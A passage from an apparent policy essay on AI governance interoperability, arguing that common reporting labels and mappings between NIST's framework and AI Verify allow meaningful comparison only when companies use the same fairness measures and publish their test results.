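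Supporters reply that a common language helps regulators and civil society groups hold companies to account. Howell and Ifayemi expect common documents to make models from different countries easier to compare. A regulator could notice that one developer had left out a test its competitors reported, and a campaign group could ask why.

This works only if companies measure the same thing. Wasi and colleagues propose a machine-readable label for each AI system, covering bias, energy use and data sources. Companies would have to report at least two measures of fairness, but they could choose which. One hiring firm might report that women reach the shortlist at 87% of the men's rate. Another might report how often its program rejects qualified women and qualified men. Even if both reports were accurate, an applicants' group could not tell which program was fairer.

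The comparisons that supporters hope for also require public test results. Neither NIST's framework nor AI Verify obliges companies to publish theirs, so a mapping between the two gives outsiders no new data. California's law does require large developers to publish safety reports. The comparisons therefore depend partly on binding rules of this kind, which critics fear interoperability will delay.
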